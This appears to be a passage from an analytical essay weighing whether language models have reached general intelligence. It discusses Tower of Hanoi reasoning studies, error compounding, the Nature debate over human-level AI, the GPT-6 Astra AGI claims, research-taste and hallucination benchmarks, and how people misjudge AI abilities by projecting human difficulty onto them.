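However, the theorem doesn't rule out a system that is good at all real-world problems, because nearly all the problems in its average have no pattern. The lamp has about a million possible 20-day records. Only 1,023 binary descriptions are shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than one record in 1,000 can be described in less than half its length. No person or machine can predict a patternless record better than by guessing. A system that found every pattern in the real world would still average the same score as random guessing across the theorem's problems, but it would be general in any sense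 that matters in practice.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy can't be good at infinitely many tasks, since the energy available for each would approach zero. This is convincing only for unrelated tasks. A child who learns arithmetic can use it for shopping, cooking and physics without relearning it for each. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, though it can hurt when they compete. They also call Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence infeasible. But that measure gives simple environments more weight, so the result that all methods perform equally well on average when every problem counts equally doesn't apply to it. An agent can also score well on it without mastering every environment.

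Hassabis's argument has a weakness too, because a laptop is also an approximate Turing machine. It can run any program given enough time and memory, but nobody would call it intelligent before someone had written the software. His claim that brains can *learn* anything computable is stronger, but it also assumes resources that no brain has. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but most of the others have no pattern to learn. The dispute therefore depends on how many of the problems with a pattern people can handle, and neither side offers a way to measure that.

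A comment on the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* makes a more modest claim, that people can learn "anything not everything". One person can become a surgeon, a pilot or a violinist, but doesn't have time to become all three. Even the claim that people can learn anything holds only up to some level of skill. Goldfeder and colleagues cite echolocation as something animals do well and people can't do. Some blind people do learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, though much less precisely than a bat.

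### General over which tasks?

François Chollet holds that any measure of intelligence is relative to some range of tasks. He calls human intelligence general "in a limited sense" but would still measure AI against people, because the range of tasks people can do is the only one we know how to test.

People often use "general" to mean general within some range, and this causes trouble only when they don't state the range. Goldfeder and colleagues call "general in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms, but a general practitioner is general in this sense. She treats whatever her patients come in with, but she doesn't treat animals.

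Chollet's reason for staying within the human range is a little too strong. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than a person could by thought alone, and scientists can check its predictions in a laboratory. But people chose the problem and knew what a correct answer would look like. Tests can more easily include problems people can't solve than problems they haven't thought of.

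Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that could learn to outperform people at any task they can do and could also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but it leaves out his correction for preparation. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, LeCun later said that real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. Adding that condition would make up for the omission. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't define "useful". They don't want human-level performance as the goal, but nobody could tell whether a system had met their definition without a human baseline for every task.

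Although LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about the word "general", both said in January 2026 that language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, Fortune (2026) reported. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI has reached general intelligence. They assumed that people have general intelligence and set the opposite view aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse", in a passage quoted under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

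If people are the standard example of general intelligence, a mistake that people also make can't by itself show that a machine lacks it. Chen and colleagues use this argument to defend language models that "hallucinate", or confidently make false statements, pointing out that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. The same defence was central to a 2025 dispute about a children's puzzle.

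### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution has

2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1

moves. To free the largest disc, the player first has to move all the others to the spare peg, and afterwards has to move them again to put them on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one.

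*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested models on this puzzle and three others. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering. They had to write out every move and couldn't run programs. Claude solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time. The psychologist Gary Marcus notes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that it succeeded less than 80% of the time with seven discs and almost always failed with eight.

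Several details made the failures look worse. In the eight-disc puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to reason less instead of more. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Claude also couldn't solve a puzzle in which three pairs of people have to cross a river, which takes only 11 moves.

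Critics replied that limits on answer length caused some of the failures. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A 13-disc solution would then need about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the models could use. Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 discs for this reason. But an eight-disc solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they cut their answers short, as some did in another test with a remark about not making the answer too long. Cutting answers short can't explain illegal moves near the start of a solution.

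Lawsen also found that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models had received zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismisses Lawsen's comment as a joke full of errors. Lawsen wrote the comment mostly with Claude Opus, but its objection to the river puzzle was correct. Shojaee and colleagues now use only the versions with fewer than six pairs. Their main finding still holds, because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards.

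Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disc puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are well known and probably in the training data. Writing the program shows that a model can state the method, while listing the moves shows whether it can carry out the method hundreds of times without a mistake.

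### Small errors in long solutions

Even rare slips ruin a long solution. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its chance of a perfect solution is *p* multiplied by itself once for every move:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
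| 20 | 1,048,575 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve a five-disc puzzle 73% of the time but an eight-disc puzzle only 8% of the time, because the larger puzzle takes more moves, not because the model is worse at any single move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a 10-disc puzzle with randomly relabelled discs. Accuracy fell with the number of moves much as it would if small random errors add up.

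Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and the model still failed at eight discs. That rules out unlucky word choices as the main cause, but the model can also make small errors in working out which word is best. But a constant error rate doesn't explain everything, because Claude got through more than 100 moves of a 10-disc puzzle but went wrong before move 50 with 12 discs.

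LeCun has used the same arithmetic to argue that errors in language models grow out of control as their answers get longer. Catching errors along the way can prevent this. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disc puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. In each request, the system gave the model the method and the current position and asked for only one move. It collected several answers, discarded any that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of every alternative. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and the errors are independent, this kind of vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves.

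The whole system achieved this, not GPT-4.1-mini alone, and people had supplied the method. The result still shows that a model can be part of an extremely reliable system even if it would almost certainly fail on its own.

Newer models working alone have also failed on large puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on small puzzles, then dropped sharply as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. The study dates from April, five months before GPT-6 Astra finished almost every level of ARC-AGI-3, so its results may not hold for the best current models.

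Utsho and colleagues interpret the sharp drop as a sign of shallow pattern matching, because they expected a model that really follows a method to get worse gradually. But the table also has a sharp drop, and it assumes only a constant error rate. Nor is a sharp drop evidence against generality. A system that solves every Tower of Hanoi up to seven discs and none beyond has limited capability but no gaps. The differences between puzzles are better evidence of gaps. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in the river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large river puzzles because these are rare on the web.

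### "People make that mistake too"

Marcus concedes that many people would also fail with eight discs. This is a good defence against the claim that the models fall below people, which the Apple study can't support because it tested no people. But his concession isn't a measurement either, so researchers would have to give people and models the same task to settle the matter. Someone with real discs can see the position after every move, while the models had to track it in text, so a fairer test would have people write out all 255 moves without discs. If 40% of people managed it and a model succeeded in 5% of its attempts, the model would be below human level even though most people had failed.

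The defence of hallucinations needs the same kind of evidence. People have false memories, so an occasional confident falsehood is compatible with general intelligence, but it doesn't follow that models make such errors as rarely as people do or that the errors are as easy to anticipate. One reader of Daily Nous objected that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their knowledge is thin, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable.

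The fact that people also fail is no defence against the claim that a model doesn't solve a problem reliably. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus argues that we have every right to expect machines to do what people can't. Calculators don't make arithmetical errors, and a simple program solves the Tower of Hanoi perfectly. An accountant wouldn't accept payroll software that got 8% of the payslips right just because clerks used to make mistakes too.

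Marcus wants AGI to combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. That is a sensible goal for a machine that people would trust with important work, but no person could reach it. A model that falls short of it may be unfit for such work and still be at human level.

Iman Mirzadeh, one of the leaders of the Apple study, told Marcus that its argument was never that people have no limits. He was more troubled that the models did no better when the prompt contained the method, which suggested to him that their process wasn't logical. Human failures with eight discs don't answer this point. The defence would work only if people also gained nothing from written instructions, and most people would probably gain a lot. An experiment with a few dozen volunteers could test whether they do.

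## Have language models reached general intelligence, and why do informed people disagree?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026) that the best language models are already generally intelligent. The four work at the University of California San Diego, in fields from philosophy to computer science. As one step in a longer argument, they defend models that make things up on the grounds that people do so too.

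### The argument from behaviour

They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. People are the clearest examples of general intelligence.
2. Nobody looks inside another person's head to check that they understand. We judge by what people say and which problems they solve, and no single test decides the matter.
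3. Asking for more from a machine than from a person would be a bias in favour of humans.
4. Models now do well in mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, which is stronger evidence than we demand of any individual.
5. If individual people have general intelligence, so do the models.

According to Johnson's University of California account of their article, Chen and colleagues think general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, since even experts have gaps in their own field, or universal, since nobody can do every mental task. They also think it doesn't have to work like a human brain or exceed human ability.

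Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation, where GPT-4.5 has passed for human in the Turing test. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues think models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be a requirement for general intelligence because hardly any person meets it.

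The argument compares models with individual people. Many industry leaders use a different standard, and Chen and colleagues complain that these leaders ask for perfect reliability or instant learning because those abilities would be profitable. An employer may well need them from a machine, but general intelligence in a person doesn't require them.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the article shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference is only semantic, but it affects the verdict, because a reader could agree that models have the broad competence of an educated person and still deny that they meet the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

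### Test scores and robust competence

In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues mistake good test results for general intelligence. They think AGI has always meant competence that extends to unfamiliar settings. Developers can train a model on a test's questions, or close imitations of them, and the model may then do badly at real work that differs only slightly.

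They also argue that similar behaviour can have very different causes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen, but this doesn't show that the pigeons could reason about people.

Their best evidence is a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while models tended to give a firm answer, even if the uncertainty was stated in the material. Those who defend models by saying that people fail too usually omit this kind of direct comparison.

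Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but firms can take a long time to reorganise around a new technology, and a forecast made for earlier systems is weak evidence of what later ones can do. Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI was already about replacing people in industrial and military work, yet Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat economic definitions as a recent dilution of the term.

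The best response to these critics is evidence that models can solve unfamiliar problems. They wrote soon after the *Nature* article, before GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3's private games. That run is hard to explain as success on a familiar test, but it doesn't show that models are reliable in messy real work.

Most of this dispute is about facts, and experiments could narrow it. Researchers could give people and models a task, change the setting slightly and see how much each group's results fall. A drop in the models' results would count against Chen and colleagues only if people's results fell less.

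### The look-up table

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who commented on the article at Daily Nous, argues that no amount of good output is enough to show that a machine is intelligent. A machine could pass any written test by copying its replies from an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every message a person could type, yet nobody would call the machine intelligent, only the people who wrote the table.

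Such a table could never exist, because 26 letters and a space allow about 10<sup>86</sup> possible messages of 60 characters, roughly a million times the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter. If an unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour in principle, it is an open question how small such a system could be, and he thinks language models have shown that it can be small enough to fit in the universe.

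His last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The table's size also matters more than he allows, because Chen and colleagues treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, not as proof. A model that fits in a data centre can't have stored a reply to every message, so it must produce most of its replies in some other way. The table example leaves open whether that other way counts as intelligence.

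The table would have no gaps at any level of difficulty, so it would count as perfectly general on the curve of success against difficulty. Maudlin's disagreement with Chen and colleagues is therefore almost entirely about the meaning of "intelligence" rather than "general". Someone who only wants to know which problems a system can solve could accept his whole argument and still use the system.

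Maudlin's second argument is better. A shopper can recognise an apple at a glance, but not in a shop that might also sell convincing fakes. Similarly, he says, asking for more evidence from a machine than from a person is not biased, because we know engineers built the machine to produce this kind of output.

The same test score can justify different conclusions about a person and a machine if we start with different expectations of them. Suppose a generally able system passes a certain test 90% of the time, and a narrow system prepared for that kind of test passes 30% of the time. A pass then triples the odds that the test-taker is generally able. If we were already 99% sure that an ordinary adult was generally able, a pass should make us 99.7% sure. If we gave a machine a 1% chance, a pass should raise that to only about 3%.

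But evidence accumulates, as Chen and colleagues point out. Ten passes on unrelated tests would multiply the odds by 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, and raise the 1% to 99.8%. This works only if the tests really are unrelated and the developer hasn't prepared the model for all of them. So once both sides agree to treat behaviour as evidence, their disagreement is about a factual question, namely what models have trained on.

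Vannacci (2026) raises a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He says we don't know how the human mind produces behaviour, but we do know that a language model produces it by statistically optimising its predictions of the next token. In his view, this already explains the model's behaviour, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation.

This argument is insufficient because knowing how a model was produced is different from knowing how it solves a geometry problem. Leon Bergen, one of the four, says "we do not understand why we were successful". Even a complete explanation wouldn't rule out intelligence. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists explained every human thought through the firing of nerve cells. Vannacci and the four disagree more about what "intelligence" means and which explanations rule it out than about what models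 do.

### Bodies, goals and a human-centred definition

Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, found an inconsistency in the article. It defines general intelligence by reference to what people can do, but when critics say that AGI would need a body because people also move around and handle things, Chen and colleagues accuse them of a human-centred bias. Their example is an alien who communicates only by radio, whom everyone would consider intelligent. Story agrees that the alien might be intelligent, but says that if it lacks a core human ability such as controlling movement, it doesn't have general intelligence as the article defines it.

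Chen and colleagues could reply that moving a limb isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows a few exceptions. They also mention Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. These replies support a narrower conclusion, that models can do almost all the mental tasks that people can do through words and a screen. Story and Chen's group may agree on all the facts, but they differ over which range of tasks "general" covers. The article would be clearer if it named one range and kept to it.

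Will Conner objects at Daily Nous that the serious version of the demand for a body is that a generally intelligent system must respond to feedback from its surroundings, not that it must have limbs. He also finds it plausible that such a system must form new goals when it meets something new. Chen and colleagues admit that models don't start anything unprompted, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Conner thinks they offer too little argument, less than he would accept from a student.

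This exchange is now partly out of date, because GPT-6 Astra worked out its goals from feedback in ARC-AGI-3. But it played only because someone had told it to win, so it finds goals within a task and doesn't choose its tasks. Whether general intelligence requires choosing tasks again depends on how it is defined.

### Learning speed and the first language models

People learn a language from far less text than a model needs. Chen and colleagues say this doesn't matter, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of their current play, but by François Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, and an employer who plans to teach both a new game would prefer that one. The AI researcher Joscha Bach takes a similar view in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He thinks a truly intelligent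 system would have read far less than people and reason much better. Both sides accept that models need huge amounts of data, but they disagree about whether intelligence is a skill or the ability to acquire skills.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google goes further than Chen and colleagues. In Musser's article he says "We got AGI when we started to have language", and he counts even the first large language models as general. He argues that predicting the next word of any text requires grammar and extensive knowledge of the world, so a system trained for this one task can attempt an open-ended range of others. He treats how intelligent a system is as a separate question from whether it is general.

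A model that can attempt any task is general in a weaker sense than one with no gaps in its abilities. GPT-3 would try almost any request put into words, but it failed a problem about moving gumballs between two bowls that children solve easily. Agüera y Arcas can therefore be right to call GPT-3 general even if someone who measures its gaps is also right to call it patchy.

### The declarations of September 2026

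OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he nevertheless told reporters "I think we're there" and left readers to decide for themselves. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

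He was more careful in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a forecast about how people will use the term "AGI", and it could come true even if they don't agree on what the term means.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was blunter. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", congratulated OpenAI and added that 400,000 more of Nvidia's processors were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and sold it the chips used to train the model. That financial interest is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, though it doesn't make his claim false.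 Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reports that Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, which, if true, means that it didn't arrive with a model released six months later.

Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped to write the definition based on a well-educated adult but now pointed to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester thinks several of these tasks would take superintelligence. A system has to complete eight of the ten, so no person could pass if three or more are beyond any individual.

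Two academics whom Information Age interviewed were also unconvinced. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales would be amazed if Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities" and expects it to fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. Such failures would refute a claim that Astra matches all human abilities, but might not refute a claim that it matches almost all of them. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asked which humans OpenAI meant by "generally smarter than humans", at what, and with which tools. She thinks nobody can say whether Astra has reached general intelligence until these questions are answered.

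OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and also said it was "sort of" here. People in this argument disagreed about which tests a model should be judged on and what scores it would need before it counted as AGI. Few of them disputed Astra's test scores.

### Comparing GPT-6 Astra with the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society found that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, test or threshold for AGI, so it compared the published evidence about GPT-6 Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades.

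Astra's scores vary widely. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. But it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through typed commands. The list gives no human scores, so these percentages don't show how Astra compares with people.

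Many older proposals instead use real-world tasks. The Coffee Test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, the Robot Student Test requires it to earn a university degree, and the Employment Test requires it to do paid jobs. People who accept the Coffee Test will say that a model without a body fails, while those who agree with Chen and colleagues that general intelligence doesn't require a body will ignore that test. The society concludes that no test for AGI is generally accepted and that several of the proposed dimensions remain untested on Astra.

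For Turing's imitation game, the comparison lists only "prior GPT evidence", or results from earlier models. The society warns about crediting one model with another's results in its discussion of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question that OpenAI solved within days of the launch. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. The discovery is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but not of Astra's own ability to make it.

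A list of the best results from several models describes what they can do as a group, just as MMLU's expert score describes a group of specialists. If one model can prove theorems and another can operate a computer, but neither can do both, then neither is general. A company could connect the two and fairly claim that the combined system is general, as long as it tested that system and the models worked together without a person choosing between them.

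### Proofs of open problems

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

This result weakens one of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' arguments. They had dismissed earlier AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems were obscure and might have remained unsolved for lack of attention. The Navier–Stokes problem carries a million-dollar prize, and experts had worked on it for decades.

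The critics also said that the Erdős proofs mostly recombined known techniques, an objection that is harder to settle. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it. But human mathematicians also build on each other's methods, and few would call a colleague's solution of a prize problem mere recombination. The critics need to say how much originality they require and apply the same standard to people.

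A proof of this kind shows very high capability on one problem but is little evidence about gaps elsewhere. It is also hard to compare with human performance, because a fair counterpart to 10,000 agents might be the whole field of fluid mathematics, which hadn't solved the problem, rather than a single mathematician. In Musser's article, Ben Goertzel compares Astra with himself. He finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do, and that it lacks a creative spark. Goertzel is an AI pioneer, so a model that merely matches him is well above the average person in his field.

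### Judging research proposals

No computer can check a researcher's choice of which idea to pursue. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make this choice in AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

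The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Given both proposals, a model has to pick the one the researcher preferred, so random guessing would get 50%.

| Who chose | Agreement with the researcher's preference |
|---|---|
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, the best model | 60% |
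| The weakest model | about 41% |
| Guessing | 50% |

Almost all the models scored too close to 50% to rule out luck. Newer models haven't clearly improved. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November, two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

The models failed partly because they put too much weight on how well each proposal answered its set question, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions but only 60% of all pairs, so it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. That is worse than guessing, so it was consistently applying the wrong standard. Better instructions or training might correct this error more easily than a complete lack of judgement.

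The human figure of 77% also has limitations. It comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, and it covers only pairs that at least one researcher found clear. Before the discussions, and without a filter for confidence, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which is hardly better than the models. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal. The answer key consists of researchers' opinions, so a model with better judgement would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Only the results of the research could show who was right, and nobody has carried out all 50 proposals in the benchmark.

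*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests the same ability differently, by checking whether models anticipate the problems and methods that researchers later choose. A proposal that matches no human choice could still be good, but experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI judged such proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that matched none of the models' ideas. This result counts against the models, though the comparison favours people because their ideas had already survived long enough to become papers.

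Chen and colleagues could accept all of this. Most people would probably also do little better than chance on TASTE, so a model that scores 60% may be above the average person and below the specialist. Critics who expect AGI to run its own research will compare the model with specialists and count the same 60% as a failure.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on factual questions they can't answer correctly. In November 2026 it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, had guessed on 59% of such questions. In October the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

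OpenAI's own figures are very different. Fortune (2026) found that early versions of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a "hallucination rate" of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% later the same day. Such rates depend on the denominator. If a model knows the answers to 90 questions out of 100 and guesses wrongly on six of the other ten, it has given false answers to 60% of the questions it couldn't answer, but to only 6% of all the questions. A user who asks mostly easy questions will therefore rarely notice false answers, but they will come up often for someone whose questions are at the edge of the model's knowledge.

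Without human results on the same questions, these rates can't show whether models fall below human level. They do show a weakness in how models judge their own knowledge, though Gemini 4 Argon's low rate of 4% shows that language models can avoid it. However, a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so the two results can't be combined to describe a single model's abilities.

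## How do comparisons with people shape what the public believes?

Most people judge a language model from a headline, a launch announcement or a few answers to their own questions, without reading a benchmark's detailed results. They have to guess how it will do at everything else, and experiments suggest that they guess much as they would about another person.

### Hard successes and easy mistakes

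With people, this kind of guess usually works. Someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add up a bill, and someone who can't add up a bill is unlikely to solve the equation. Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be strong or weak at maths. Strong people solve 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak people solve 80% and 10%. A single result then changes the odds as follows:

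| What the stranger does | Chance that the stranger is strong at maths |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% |
| Solves a hard problem | 86% |
| Fails a hard problem | 31% |
| Fails an easy problem | 5% |

When people estimate a stranger's ability, a success on a hard problem or a failure on an easy one changes their estimate most. This works only if problems that are hard for most people are also hard for the stranger. ChatGPT once passed an MBA exam but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". If a model fails one in five problems regardless of how hard people find them, a mistake on an easy problem is no stronger evidence of low ability than a mistake on a hard one.

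Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call the habit of judging AI by human difficulty "human projection". They describe it with a simple formula:

perceived difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × AI difficulty

If *λ* is 0, the user knows exactly which tasks are difficult for the AI, and if it is 1, the user judges difficulty only by what is difficult for people.

One study compared people and ChatGPT on 414 multiple-choice maths problems from the TIMSS school tests. Adults recruited online got 67% right, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82%. The share of people who failed a problem had almost no relation to whether ChatGPT solved it. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including the easiest.

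Another 911 people then predicted ChatGPT's chance of solving each of ten of the problems, with a small payment for accuracy. Their average prediction was 80%, very close to its actual success rate. But they overestimated ChatGPT on the easiest problems, where they predicted about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they predicted 65%.

A separate group of 222 people made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person, and their predictions fell more steeply, from about 85% to 30%. This could mean that people only partly assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. However, among those most optimistic about other people's maths, predictions fell about as gently as they did for ChatGPT, so part of the difference seems to come from a belief that machines are better at maths.

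Dreyfuss and Raux also measured how seeing one result changes people's predictions. Participants predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a very hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and then revised their prediction. The researchers estimated that predictions rose about 13 percentage points more after ChatGPT solved a very hard problem than after it solved a very easy one. Predictions fell about five points more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, so difficulty mattered much less for failures than for successes.

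Silly mistakes had a larger effect in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some misunderstandings were more natural than others. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more natural mistake than a recommendation of baby food.

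The strange mistakes reduced people's confidence in Dewey's performance 80% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles. Among those who had seen understandable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Since parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, many participants were turning down a good tool. The effect on actual use is less certain, because only about 15 people in the first group and six in the second went on to use Dewey.

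People also project human preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. Their predictions were only 8–20% of the way from the average human choice to GPT-4o's actual choice.

### From one answer to everything else

People seem to start with high expectations of AI across very different subjects. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12 questions, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. Without feedback, they expected another person to beat them by 0.8 questions and an AI system by 3.0.

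Other participants saw the partner's real score after every set, and their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets. But after 16 sets, they still gave the more accurate AI systems score estimates about 0.6 questions higher than those they gave equally accurate people.

The participants also expected an AI system's performance to vary less from topic to topic than a person's. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), which reviews experiments of this kind, describes a "general intelligence bias", a tendency to see an AI system as a unified intelligence despite evidence to the contrary. An early failure can instead lead people to underestimate a system. People also tend to make all-or-nothing judgements about whether a model can do something.

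In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how much people conclude from a single answer. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The 18,972 judgements covered 79 tasks, including the 57 subjects of MMLU.

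For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey to predict when people would change it. BERT's predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For instance, it predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect people's confidence in a model's chemistry, but a wrong answer would be more likely to lower it.

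These results can be consistent with the idea that people see AI as one unified intelligence. Kelly and colleagues measured what people expected in advance, while Vafa and colleagues measured how much one answer changed those expectations. Someone who already expects a model to be good at everything has little reason to change their mind after a right answer.

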